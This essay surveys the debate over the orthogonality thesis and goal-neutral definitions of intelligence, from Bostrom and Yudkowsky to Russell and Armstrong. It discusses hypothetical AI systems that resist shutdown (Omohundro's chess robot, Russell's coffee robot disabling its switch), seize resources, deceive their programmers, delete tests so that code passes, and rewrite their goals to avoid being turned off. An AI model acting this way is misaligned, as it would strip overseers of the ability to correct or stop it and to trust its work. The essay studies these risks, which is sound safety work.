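Some critics argue more generally that any definition of intelligence involves values, because intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) gives "open-minded" as an example. Calling someone open-minded describes how they tend to behave and praises them for handling evidence well. Similarly, calling someone intelligent usually reports an ability and expresses admiration.

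*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes how people have used claims about mental ability to justify power. Aristotle argued that people who possess reason should rule and that those who lack it are slaves by nature. This view was far from dominant for the next two thousand years, when Christians valued piety more and kings claimed a divine or inherited right to rule. It became attractive again from the seventeenth century on, as republicans looked for an alternative to hereditary rule and European powers tried to justify conquest.

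The word "intelligence" was not very common in English until the late nineteenth century. According to Cave, it then spread as part of eugenics, a movement that wanted to improve human stock through selective breeding. Binet had designed his test to identify children who needed special education, but a group of American psychologists active in eugenics turned it into a tool for ranking people. They tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank "races" by intelligence, and later admitted the analysis was baseless.

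Cave takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't propose dropping the word. He suggests that this history helps explain why people fear superintelligent machines. If a culture has long held that the more intelligent are natural masters, people in it will readily imagine that intelligent machines would enslave them. That may explain some of the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Bostrom's argument relies on resources being useful for almost any goal, not on anyone's right to rule.

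The value Cave finds in the word is also mostly about status. People believed that intelligent people deserved to govern, have children or go to a good college, which is different from believing that they had good goals. We can admire a swindler's intelligence and still think the swindle was wrong. So "intelligence" could be a thick concept even if a goal-neutral definition captured everything it describes.

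### Values in the choice of tasks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also argue that people who build a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, have to decide which tasks matter, because nobody can test a system on every possible task. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, averages the scores on eight tasks. HELM, a later benchmark, includes a test of whether models can detect toxic language, and its designers openly chose tasks for their social importance. Definitions of AGI involve the same kind of choice. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which gives unpaid work less importance.

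Values can influence which abilities we count as intelligence without being part of those abilities. If a town tests future lifeguards on swimming rather than singing, the choice reflects what the town cares about. But how fast an applicant swims doesn't depend on the town's values, and a fast swimmer may be cruel.

Overall scores are more complicated because someone has to choose the weights. Suppose model A scores 90 on mathematics and 50 on detecting toxic language, while model B scores 60 and 85. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 72.5 to 70. If mathematics counts double, A leads by about 77 to 68. Calling one model "more intelligent" therefore partly reflects the tester's priorities.

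The correct answers to some tasks also depend on values. To score a system on detecting toxic language, someone has to decide which remarks are toxic, and people in different places may disagree. But a high score shows only that the system can predict certain people's judgements. An internet troll could use the same skill to write remarks that are only barely acceptable.

Tests can change the abilities they measure. If schools give more resources to children with high IQ scores, those children may do better later, and the test will look more accurate than it was. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think something similar happens in AI when benchmarks attract money and researchers to the types of model that already do well on them. Values then affect which abilities develop, but a system with those abilities can still have a worthless goal.

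Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li still want part of the research process to be neutral. They want researchers to use ethical values to choose tasks, and say so, but then to evaluate the research only by standards that help in finding the truth. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are more critical of universal intelligence, citing it as an example of wrongly presuming that a definition is free of values. They have a point, since somebody had to decide that reward across computable environments was worth measuring, but an agent's score still doesn't depend on whether its goals are worth having.

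### Changing the aim instead of the definition

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also worries about machines that pursue bad goals, but he does not make good goals part of intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes what he calls the standard model, in which machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. He accepts this definition of intelligence, but he thinks AI researchers should aim instead to build beneficial machines, meaning machines whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives.

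Under the standard model, people give a machine an objective and it pursues that objective as if it were complete. Russell instead wants a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behavior.

Uncertainty about the objective can give a machine a reason to let a person stop it. Suppose a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person it serves and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it asks first, and the person knows what they want, the plan goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain about the objective would gain nothing by asking.

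By Russell's standards, the paperclip machine is intelligent but not beneficial. It might even be excellent at working out what people want, because that would help it deceive them. Russell's proposal is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and the thesis is a good reason to want something like it. The proposal leaves a hard question about what counts as "our" objectives, since people's objectives conflict and some are bad. Russell's machine learns what people prefer and isn't supposed to have competing goals of its own, whereas the machine Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagine could tell people that their goal was not worth pursuing.

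Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, also keeps intelligence goal-neutral and has a separate part of the system question goals. In his terms, intelligence optimizes for a goal, while wisdom governs whether and how the system may pursue it. Before an AI system acts, a "wisdom layer" would have to state how far ahead it considers consequences, whose interests it counts, and which losses would be irreversible. It could then change the objective, choose a reversible action, refuse, or refer the decision to people. People would also control changes to the layer's rules. Chang defends the design with eight cases, including social media and Odysseus tied to the mast, and leaves the formulas and experiments to later work.

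Chang's opening examples fit the distinction between intelligence and wisdom less well than he suggests. In one, a patient relieves back pain with medication and ignores the injury that causes it. In another, a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up a repository, and it deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. Chang treats both as intelligence without wisdom. But the patient presumably wants to be healthy and the programmer wants code that works, so both cases could equally be failures to find good means, which a definition like Bostrom's could count as lapses of intelligence. The paperclip machine is a better example for Chang, because its planning is flawless and only its goal is bad.

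Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would already be wise, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. On this view, the system would look far ahead, consider the people it affects and avoid irreversible losses, because these things matter for almost any goal. He concedes that smarter systems do this better on average. One of his replies is that intelligence can't imply wisdom, because the orthogonality thesis is true and would be false if it did. This reply won't persuade people who doubt the orthogonality thesis because they think intelligence implies wisdom.

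He also points out that language models have become much more capable while still flattering their users and making things up. Greater capability has not removed these faults so far, but that can't show that no amount of intelligence would. A better answer is that considering people is not the same as caring about them, since the paperclip machine would consider people very carefully, but only as possible obstacles.

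### Would a different word change anything?

The main objection to definitions that include norms is Yudkowsky's point that relabelling a machine that builds Dyson spheres doesn't make it any less powerful. This applies equally to definitions based on care and those based on choosing goals. We can also state the orthogonality thesis without the word "intelligence", by saying that a system could be extremely good at prediction, planning and finding means while having almost any final goal. People who think real intelligence includes wisdom or compassion can accept that statement.

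The best reply is that a definition can include an empirical claim. Binet put judgement at the center of intelligence after seeing that a child could have an extraordinary memory and still be unable to cope, so he had evidence about which abilities matter in practical life. Similarly, someone who includes the questioning of goals in intelligence may be predicting what competence requires. Perhaps a system that can't form its own problems, as Weinbaum and Veitas would have it, will always be limited to the kinds of problem that people set for it. Perhaps broad competence needs what the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon call general intelligence, which includes reflection on goals, or needs values to filter what is relevant, as the systems theorist Francis Heylighen suggests. If so, the paperclip machine would be less powerful than Bostrom imagines, whether or not we called it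 intelligent.

This prediction, unlike a choice of words, could turn out to be wrong. If a system with a fixed final goal did as well as any other across a wide range of unfamiliar problems, we would have learned nothing about competence from the broader definition. It also matters which goals the system has to question. A scientist who drops a dull problem for a more promising one may be changing only an instrumental goal, and the paperclip machine could do the same in its research on steel. To use the prediction against the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that broad competence also requires an agent to revise its final goals, and that the revised goals would be better than making paperclips.

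## How did the goal-neutral definition enter the argument?

Bostrom described the paperclip machine nine years before he used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve goals. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined a superintelligence, as he had in a 1998 article, as a mind far better than the most capable people at almost everything, including scientific creativity, "general wisdom" and social skills. Because this definition includes wisdom, a machine that planned brilliantly but had no sense of what mattered might not have counted as superintelligent. Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. He suggested that we could ask it, for example, how we would judge an outcome if we had better memories and had thought about the question for a very long time.

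Bostrom thought the machine's designers would have to choose its original motivations, and he didn't conclude that these would be good. The machine might want only to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt, or only to make as many paperclips as possible. Whatever its top goal was, it would tend to keep it, just as a true friend would not try to become someone who wanted to hurt you. People often can't identify their own top goal and may not have one, so Bostrom recommended building the machine with an explicit one. His separation of goals from ability in 2003 was therefore partly a proposal about design.

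Bostrom did not explain how an intellect with superhuman general wisdom could devote itself to paperclips. The machine might know what is worthwhile and ignore it, but if wisdom includes caring about what is worthwhile, his example conflicts with his definition. Either way, he had separated goals from ability without relying on a narrow definition of intelligence, so such a definition is unlikely to be what convinced him. Despite this separation, he concluded that developing superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimize overall risk, because it could help with other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

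### Cheesecakes and chess robots

Yudkowsky (2006) separated "capability" from "motive" in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He wrote that a superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine might not want to make them. He found the same mistake among pessimists, who argued that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, and optimists, who argued that it could save millions of lives. Both groups assumed that the AI would decide to do so.

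Yudkowsky then called the distinction useful but anthropomorphic, because it assumes that capability and motive are separate in every kind of mind. He preferred to talk about an optimization process, a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. For example, when a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict where you will end up without being able to predict the turns. We identify such a process partly by its target, so capability and motive need not be separate parts of a machine.

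The target could still be almost anything, but Yudkowsky based this on the huge variety of possible designs, not on a definition of intelligence. He wrote that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. He also warned readers against making predictions about all possible minds, and said engineers would have to choose a particular process whose effects they had good reason to expect to be beneficial.

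Legg and Hutter published their formal measure between Yudkowsky's draft and the finished book, but their stated purpose was to compare very different agents on one scale. Steve Omohundro (2009) soon used a definition much like theirs in an argument about danger. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave to AI researchers the year before, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to do so. He added that he didn't care what the goal was.

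Omohundro had to leave the goal open because he wanted his conclusion to cover almost every sufficiently powerful AI. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while switched off, so it will resist being switched off. More resources would help it play, so it will try to take them. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself. It will protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal might stop playing. Omohundro compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

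Omohundro supported this with economics. According to the expected utility theorem, which he traced to John von Neumann, an agent must act as if it had a consistent scale of values, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. The theorem doesn't specify what the agent should value, so this way of thinking about rational choice was goal-neutral decades before he applied it to the dangers of AI, and nobody can have devised it for that purpose.

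But Omohundro's definition also requires a system to have a goal and act on it. An oracle that answered questions but had no goal would not count as an intelligent system, however good its answers were. The definition therefore excludes some of the likeliest exceptions to his conclusion. However, Omohundro also said his conclusion covered all the systems researchers had discussed at the conference, and that claim could be wrong because it is about actual designs.

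He ended by recommending that engineers give artificial intelligence human values, so that it would have wisdom as well as intelligence. Five years earlier, Bostrom had counted wisdom as part of superintelligence.

### Benevolence as a further question

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. The machine might benefit from being kind, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argued that none of these would be likely or sufficient unless people deliberately designed the machine that way and the conditions were right.

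The blogger Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, described a talk in which Fox explained the problem with relying on kindness that is motivated by its usefulness. Such kindness depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and people may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. This claim is about power, and its strength doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. The claim in the title of Fox and Shulman's paper does, because superintelligence would imply benevolence if we defined intelligence to include it.

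In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treated the independence of values from intelligence as an assumption that could be false, not as true by definition. He began with the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Working out what is worth doing is arguably an intellectual activity, so Good's definition may include it. When Chalmers considered how people might constrain a machine's values, he noted that most of his discussion assumed, with Hume, that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right instead, people would have less control over the values of a superintelligent machine, but a more rational machine might also have better values.

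### "For our purposes"

In *The Superintelligent Will*, published two years later, Bostrom wrote that "for our purposes", "intelligence" would roughly correspond to the capacity for instrumental reasoning. He stipulated this narrower definition for the paper and did not present it as a theory of what intelligence is. Under this definition, a machine no longer had to be wise to count as intelligent, so Bostrom did not have to explain how a generally wise machine could want only paperclips.

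He said he chose this definition because instrumental rationality is the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. He acknowledged that we might also want to know whether their behavior was prudent or morally justified, but he didn't want those questions to distract people from the possibility that a system could fail those standards and still be very powerful.

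Bostrom's reason is a good one. Someone playing against WorstFish, the bot that picks the worst move it can find, needs to know that it is trying to lose and how well it analyses positions. Deciding whether losing is a worthwhile goal would not help them predict its moves. But skill at finding means is not enough to predict behavior, since a brilliant planner could do almost anything. Bostrom suggested three further ways to predict what a system would do. We might know which goal the designers had successfully built into it. We might have copied the system from a human brain, in which case it could inherit human motives. If we knew almost nothing about its final goal, we could still ask which instrumental goals would help with nearly any final goal.

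If broad competence required good judgement about final goals, the definition would leave out something that affects what systems can do, making it less useful for prediction. Some supporters of broader definitions could answer him this way.

Bostrom acknowledged some of his sources. He quoted Yudkowsky's chapter on the bug-eyed monsters of old magazine covers, giant insects that had no reason to be attracted to the human women they carried off. He also credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers on instrumental goals, but he disliked the word "drive" because we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps people achieve many of their goals. When he defined intelligence, however, he discussed Hume and Parfit and did not cite Legg and Hutter. His definition resembles theirs, but that isn't enough to show that he got it from them.

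Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cited Legg for the idea that intelligence means achieving goals in a wide variety of environments. They accepted his informal definition but not his formula, which measures success at earning reward. They wanted a measure that also covered goals about the state of the world, such as how many paperclips exist.

Muehlhauser and Helm then avoided the word "intelligence" because of its connotations. They cited studies in which people associated intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and a lack of it with being dishonest and unreliable. Chinese people's concepts of intelligence also tended to include modesty and perseverance. Muehlhauser and Helm thought people who admire intelligence would assume that a highly intelligent machine had other good traits too, so they wrote "machine superoptimizer" instead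 of "machine superintelligence". They explained that such a machine would not necessarily be honest, or modest enough to decide that it had made enough paperclips.

Armstrong had the same worry. In *General purpose intelligence*, he compared the orthogonality thesis to Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent, but he preferred "intelligence" and "final goals" to "reason" and "morality" because they are "normatively thinner", meaning they carry less of a value judgement. He thought even "intelligence" had too many connotations and "efficiency" would be better. He kept "intelligence" only because terms such as "artificial intelligence" were well established. His revisions went in the same direction. His example of a goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence was "I want to be an idiot!" in the draft he posted online and "I want to be much less efficient!" in the published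 paper.

Armstrong also set aside the debate over moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, to focus on the mainly empirical question of which motivations people could program into an AI. He admitted that someone who rejects moral realism might find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need a defense, but he thought it worth defending because other writers had argued that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, or that AIs would tend toward certain moral systems.

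Armstrong, Muehlhauser and Helm all wanted to replace the word "intelligence" because they thought its ordinary meaning favored their opponents by encouraging people to expect good character along with ability. If their case had depended on people's admiration for intelligence, they would have had no reason to replace the word. But "superoptimizer" isn't neutral either. It suggests a machine that maximizes one quantity, which makes the paperclip example seem more natural.

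### From Bostrom's book to Russell's

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom again used a broader definition, calling a superintelligence any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition no longer mentions general wisdom, but the domains could include moral philosophy. In the chapter on motivation, he still used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The two definitions are compatible if a machine can be excellent at moral philosophy without acting on its conclusions. Bostrom had needed the same assumption in 2003, and it does not follow from the narrow definition.

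Cannon pointed out in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) that Bostrom had also reworded the thesis. Bostrom no longer described the constraints on combining intelligence and goals as "weak". He also dropped the claim that possible agents can "freely vary" along the two axes, and wrote that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal. Cannon approved of dropping "weak", but he thought that the exceptions Bostrom admitted still defeated the thesis, strictly speaking, because many goals are too complex for many minds and others would undermine themselves. He accepted that final goals could vary much more than our experience of humans and animals suggests. His objection was about the number of exceptions, and he could have made it under either kind of definition.

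Legg and Hutter's definition also became part of the case for taking AI risk seriously. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) begins its account of AGI with the definition, followed immediately by the orthogonality thesis and then instrumental goals. This link is well documented, since Hutter co-wrote both the definition and the review.

Everitt and colleagues argued that the definition "measures what matters for control". They wrote that if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is much more intelligent, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. This doesn't follow from the formula alone, which combines an agent's results across infinitely many environments. An agent with a higher total can still lose in the one environment it shares with its rival. Deep Blue, for instance, has a very low score but would beat a higher-scoring basic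 learner at chess. Everitt and colleagues have a stronger case if the more intelligent agent is better at nearly everything that matters in our world, as people usually imagine.

Everitt and colleagues also concluded that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that intelligence doesn't guarantee such goals. Showing that they won't emerge would require evidence about how people build and train AI systems.

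Russell also kept the goal-neutral definition in *Human Compatible*, published the following year. He thought that leaving goals out of the definition of intelligence was a reason to pay more attention to them.

### One premise, two conclusions

People have also used the separation between intelligence and goals to argue that there is little to fear from AI. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use novel means to attain a goal, and held that the goals themselves are not part of it. He argued that humans combine intelligence with a desire for dominance because we evolved by natural selection, a competitive process, and that an intelligence designed by engineers need not want to dominate anyone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse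 intelligence with the drive to dominate because both are part of our history as social primates.

Pinker and LeCun separate intelligence from goals much as Bostrom and Russell do, but only Bostrom and Russell are alarmed, so the definition can't explain why they disagree about the danger. It may help explain why none of them counts on greater intelligence alone to replace a machine's bad final goals with good ones. But they may have chosen the definition because they already held this view.

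Bostrom could accept that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, since in 2003 he had already described a superintelligence with no desire to revolt. The two sides disagree about instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. If that is right, a machine that did not want power for its own sake could still seek it as a means to its final goal.

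Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Suppose it gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can expect 0.98 points if it leaves its off switch alone, and 1 point if it can disable the switch without penalty. It will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no dislike of people.

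In an online exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. They could, for example, deduct 0.1 points for disabling the switch. The robot would then expect 0.9 points if it disabled the switch and 0.98 if it didn't, so it would leave the switch alone. But if the chance of someone switching it off rose to 20%, the robot would expect only 0.8 points for leaving the switch alone, and would disable it. A bigger penalty would solve this, but designers would have to know how big to make it and which other actions to penalize. LeCun expected them to manage this and to correct mistakes as they went, but Russell did not think we could rely on that.

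Other critics reject instrumental convergence at an earlier step. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, to object to the idea that a chess robot would protect itself. In *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, granted that it can be useful to describe an AI as having goals, but argued that algorithms for specific problems have no use or meaning outside the search space that people define for them. A chess program searches through chess moves, and stopping someone from pulling the plug is not a chess move. This is a good reply if Omohundro's robot is only a chess program, but a much weaker one if the robot can also plan physical actions, because its search could then include guarding the plug.

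*Instrumental Divergence* asks why an intelligent agent must have desires at all. Perhaps it could play chess, write emails and manage someone's finances without wanting anything. Instrumental convergence would then have little bearing on it, because it would have no final goal that power could serve. We can't tell from a goal-neutral definition whether such systems are possible, or whether developers would be content to build only those.

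Another of Pinker's arguments fits less well with his separation of intelligence from goals. He thought that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so a machine clever enough to take over the world would not be stupid enough to cause a disaster by misunderstanding an order. Such a machine may well understand the order, but if being smart is different from wanting something, as he also held, it could understand exactly what people meant and still not want to do it.

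## Is the orthogonality thesis true by definition?

If "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are, it may seem obvious that an intelligent agent could have any goal. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the orthogonality thesis "trivial, false or meaningless/confused". Belrose argues that the thesis is trivial if it is only about which agents are possible, and false if it is about how probable they are. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* tries to answer this charge.

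A definition can leave out something that the thing it defines depends on. If we define a fast runner as someone who covers a distance in little time, we haven't mentioned lungs, but a fast runner still needs good ones. Similarly, a goal-neutral definition of intelligence doesn't specify an agent's goals, but it could still be that only agents with certain goals can become very good at achieving them.

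If intelligence were defined to require worthwhile goals, the orthogonality thesis would be false by definition. A goal-neutral definition avoids this, but the thesis might still be false for other reasons.

The thesis is about final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. If intelligence is defined as general skill at reaching goals, it follows that an intelligent agent could make paperclips if someone paid it to, but not that an equally skilled agent could want paperclips for their own sake. Bostrom passes over this distinction quickly when he writes that intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". That is true of a chess program's search, but whether it is true of every kind of highly intelligent mind depends on facts about minds, not on the definition.

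People have used the thesis to make at least four claims:

- **Possible:** a highly intelligent agent could exist with almost any final goal.
- **Buildable:** people, or AI systems that people build, could make such agents.
- **No harder:** a strange final goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the task itself.
- **Likely:** the intelligent systems that people actually build will often have strange or harmful final goals.

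A goal-neutral definition can help only with the claim that such agents are possible, and it doesn't fully establish even that. In the comments on Armstrong's draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Wei Dai suggested that an AI might need "philosophical ability" (the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalize) to improve itself beyond some level of intelligence. The same ability might reliably lead it to settle on one particular goal, in which case every agent above that level would have that goal. If the orthogonality thesis were true by definition, this scenario would contradict itself. It may be far-fetched, but it is consistent even with defining intelligence as only skill at reaching goals.

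Armstrong replied that we don't know enough about philosophy to rule the scenario out or to call it likely. Another commenter asked why philosophical ability should lead to a particular goal when mathematical ability would not. Dai answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that a perfect philosopher might find every goal arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. Someone else pointed out that an agent with a definite goal would not get closer to it by adopting a less arbitrary one. Dai doubted that people have definite goals, and an AI might start out equally unclear about its own.

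Even an obvious claim can be worth making if people deny it. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* gives the example of Yudkowsky, who once argued for building a superintelligence because it would work out the meaning of life and achieve it. He later changed his mind, partly because of the reasoning behind the orthogonality thesis. A commenter replied that people could reject Yudkowsky's early argument without accepting the thesis. They might think, for instance, that life has no meaning for a machine to find.

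### If some beliefs motivate by themselves

If Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, an agent could learn everything and still have no reason to change its final goal. Bostrom also gave three replies in case Hume was wrong, some stronger than others.

Even if anyone who believes cruelty is wrong feels some motivation to avoid it, an agent could have stronger desires. Many smokers believe they should quit but keep smoking, and a machine could similarly be motivated by its moral beliefs but always want paperclips more. This argument works only if the motivation that moral beliefs provide is limited.

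An agent could also become extremely intelligent without forming the motivating beliefs. It might master chemistry, engineering and psychology but never form a belief about what is good. The goal-neutral definition allows for this, whereas such an agent would not be highly intelligent under a definition that required moral knowledge.

*The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that gaps like this restrict the goals an agent can pursue well. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would plan badly if his goal were to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, because he would put off his pain until Tuesdays. Bostrom could answer that this isn't the man's goal, since he doesn't care about future Tuesdays. But an agent that lacks some kind of knowledge will be worse at tasks that require it, and the essay suggests that predicting people requires moral knowledge. If so,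 and if moral facts motivate whoever understands them, an agent that predicts people well would have some moral motivation.

Finally, a machine might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, so a rule about how beliefs produce desires would not apply to it. Bostrom adds the condition that it must be possible to build such a machine to pursue any given final goal. This condition is almost the orthogonality thesis itself, restricted to alien machines, so the argument gives the thesis little support unless we have some other reason to accept the condition.

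### Armstrong's machines

Armstrong tries to show that such machines are possible, and then that people could build them. In *General purpose intelligence*, he starts with ideal agents. If we can measure progress toward a goal, we can use the measurement as a reward signal. Whichever signal we give it, AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is at least as good at collecting reward as any other agent, up to a constant. AIXI is uncomputable, but some related designs are computable and also accept any reward signal. AIXItl is a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, and a Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

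The thesis is true of some AIs because of how they are built. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and if programmers write one into an AI as a separate component, they can replace it with another. Armstrong says the thesis would be "trivially true" of such an AI. Since its truth follows from the design, the thesis would still hold if we called the AI "efficient" or "powerful" instead of "intelligent".

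AIXI is a less convincing example than it looks. Armstrong wrote in his draft that AIXI works with any utility function. A commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI can maximize only a signal it senses. If we reward AIXI for making paperclips, it would maximize the reward, and it might do so by tampering with the paperclip counter instead of running the factory. The published paper refers to reward signals instead, but then every AIXI agent arguably has the same final goal, reward.

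AIXI is also the best agent only relative to a choice of reference machine, the programming language that determines which environments count as simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a bad choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They concluded that intelligence as Legg and Hutter measure it is "entirely subjective".

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett (2025) argues from this dependence that the thesis is false. He treats the reference machine as a kind of body, because it interprets everything AIXI does. In his view, every agent's intelligence depends on its body, and every body favors some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are connected. This is a good argument against the idea that one machine could be equally good at everything. But he also holds that every body can be optimal for the right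 goal, and Bostrom's thesis allows a different machine for each goal.

#### From ideal agents to real ones

AIXI can't exist in our world, so Armstrong imagines an equally powerful agent that wants to design an AI that can. This agent would build the AI to pursue the agent's own goal as effectively as possible. If it succeeds, a highly intelligent real-world agent with that goal is possible. But the best possible real-world agent with that goal might still not be very effective.

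Armstrong answers by listing what someone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that, for at least one reasonable goal, a society with a million years, huge resources and strong motivation would be unable to build an efficient AI with that goal. They must also believe that no training by reward or evolutionary pressure could produce one. He finds these claims "extraordinarily strong". He says they must also believe that a wealthy and highly motivated society could not itself achieve the goal, which he thinks conflicts with everything we know about human nature.

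That last item is less persuasive than the others, because Armstrong allows the society to be motivated by a threat. A society that makes paperclips to avoid destruction has survival as its final goal and making paperclips as an instrumental one. Someone could accept that such a society would make paperclips very well and still deny that any highly intelligent agent could want them for their own sake.

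Armstrong next considers AIs of roughly human intelligence. He points out that people's goals already vary enormously, citing religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. He thinks that if we could build a human-level AI at all, perhaps by copying a brain, we could build one with any goal that a human has ever had.

To go beyond human goals, he points out that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and that the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. His draft suggests putting the gunman and the victim into one program. A simple routine would measure paperclip production and, whenever production fell, punish the rest of the program, an intelligent planner that wanted to avoid punishment. The whole program would then behave as if it wanted paperclips.

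The planner inside the program doesn't have paperclips as its final goal, but the program as a whole arguably does. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the whole program passes. The definition of "goal" therefore matters to this argument, rather than the definition of "intelligence".

#### The argument from oracles

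The thesis seems most vulnerable for superintelligent machines, because the process that produces them might lead to only a few goals. Armstrong distinguishes two ways this could happen. Some goals might be out of reach, or nearly all superintelligences might end up with the same small set of goals. He thinks the second is very unlikely, partly because designers who suspected it would do everything they could to prevent it. He also asks why accidents and mistakes would lead to a few goals rather than a wide variety if nearly every attempt to build in a goal failed.

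He then argues that if the thesis is false, nobody can build a superintelligent oracle. If such an oracle existed, someone could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI might consider building one of three factories, and the oracle might predict that they would produce two million, five million and nine million paperclips. The AI would then build the third. By repeating this for every decision, the pair could pursue paperclips using superhuman predictions. If no superintelligent system could have that goal, the pair must be impossible. Since a human-level AI with that goal seems possible, the oracle must be impossible.

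The argument is good, but it has two gaps. First, the human-level AI has to think of the options, and a brilliant plan might never occur to it. It could ask the oracle to suggest plans, but then the oracle would have to be good at planning as well as prediction. Second, the oracle might have goals of its own. If it cared about people, it might refuse to help with a plan to turn them into paperclips. Armstrong finds it strange that an AI's ability to predict would disappear if its goals changed, but an oracle that refuses to answer can still predict. To complete the argument, we need oracles that answer honestly no matter who asks or how they plan to use the answers. Whether people can build such oracles doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means.

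### Is a strange goal harder to have?

Yudkowsky meant the orthogonality thesis to be true in practice, not because of a convenient definition. In its strong form, his thesis is that a strange goal is no harder to have than to carry out. Some goals are impossible for anyone to achieve. We could not make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, even if aliens offered us a fortune, so an agent's failure to do so would not count against the thesis. Paperclips are different, because we could make plenty of them if someone paid us.

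An agent that can modify itself has to make sure that it and any successors it builds will keep wanting paperclips. He says he would be wrong about the strong form if this were much harder for paperclips than for some other goal, such as being nice to all thinking beings.

The variety of possible minds can't establish the strong form. Some possible mind presumably believes that 2 + 2 = 5, but it would be a poor engineer because it would keep getting its measurements wrong. We need a further argument to show that wanting paperclips is different. A false belief about addition spoils plans for almost any goal, whereas wanting paperclips doesn't obviously prevent an agent from doing good physics, since good physics helps it make paperclips. This argument is about how minds work, and it could fail if wanting paperclips turned out to interfere with learning or reflection.

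#### When changing a goal pays

Like Omohundro's chess robot, a paperclip machine usually has a reason to protect its final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes cases where the machine has a reason to change that goal.

In their main story, a paperclip machine reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would have no reason to believe it, because it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires, expecting to make more paperclips that way.

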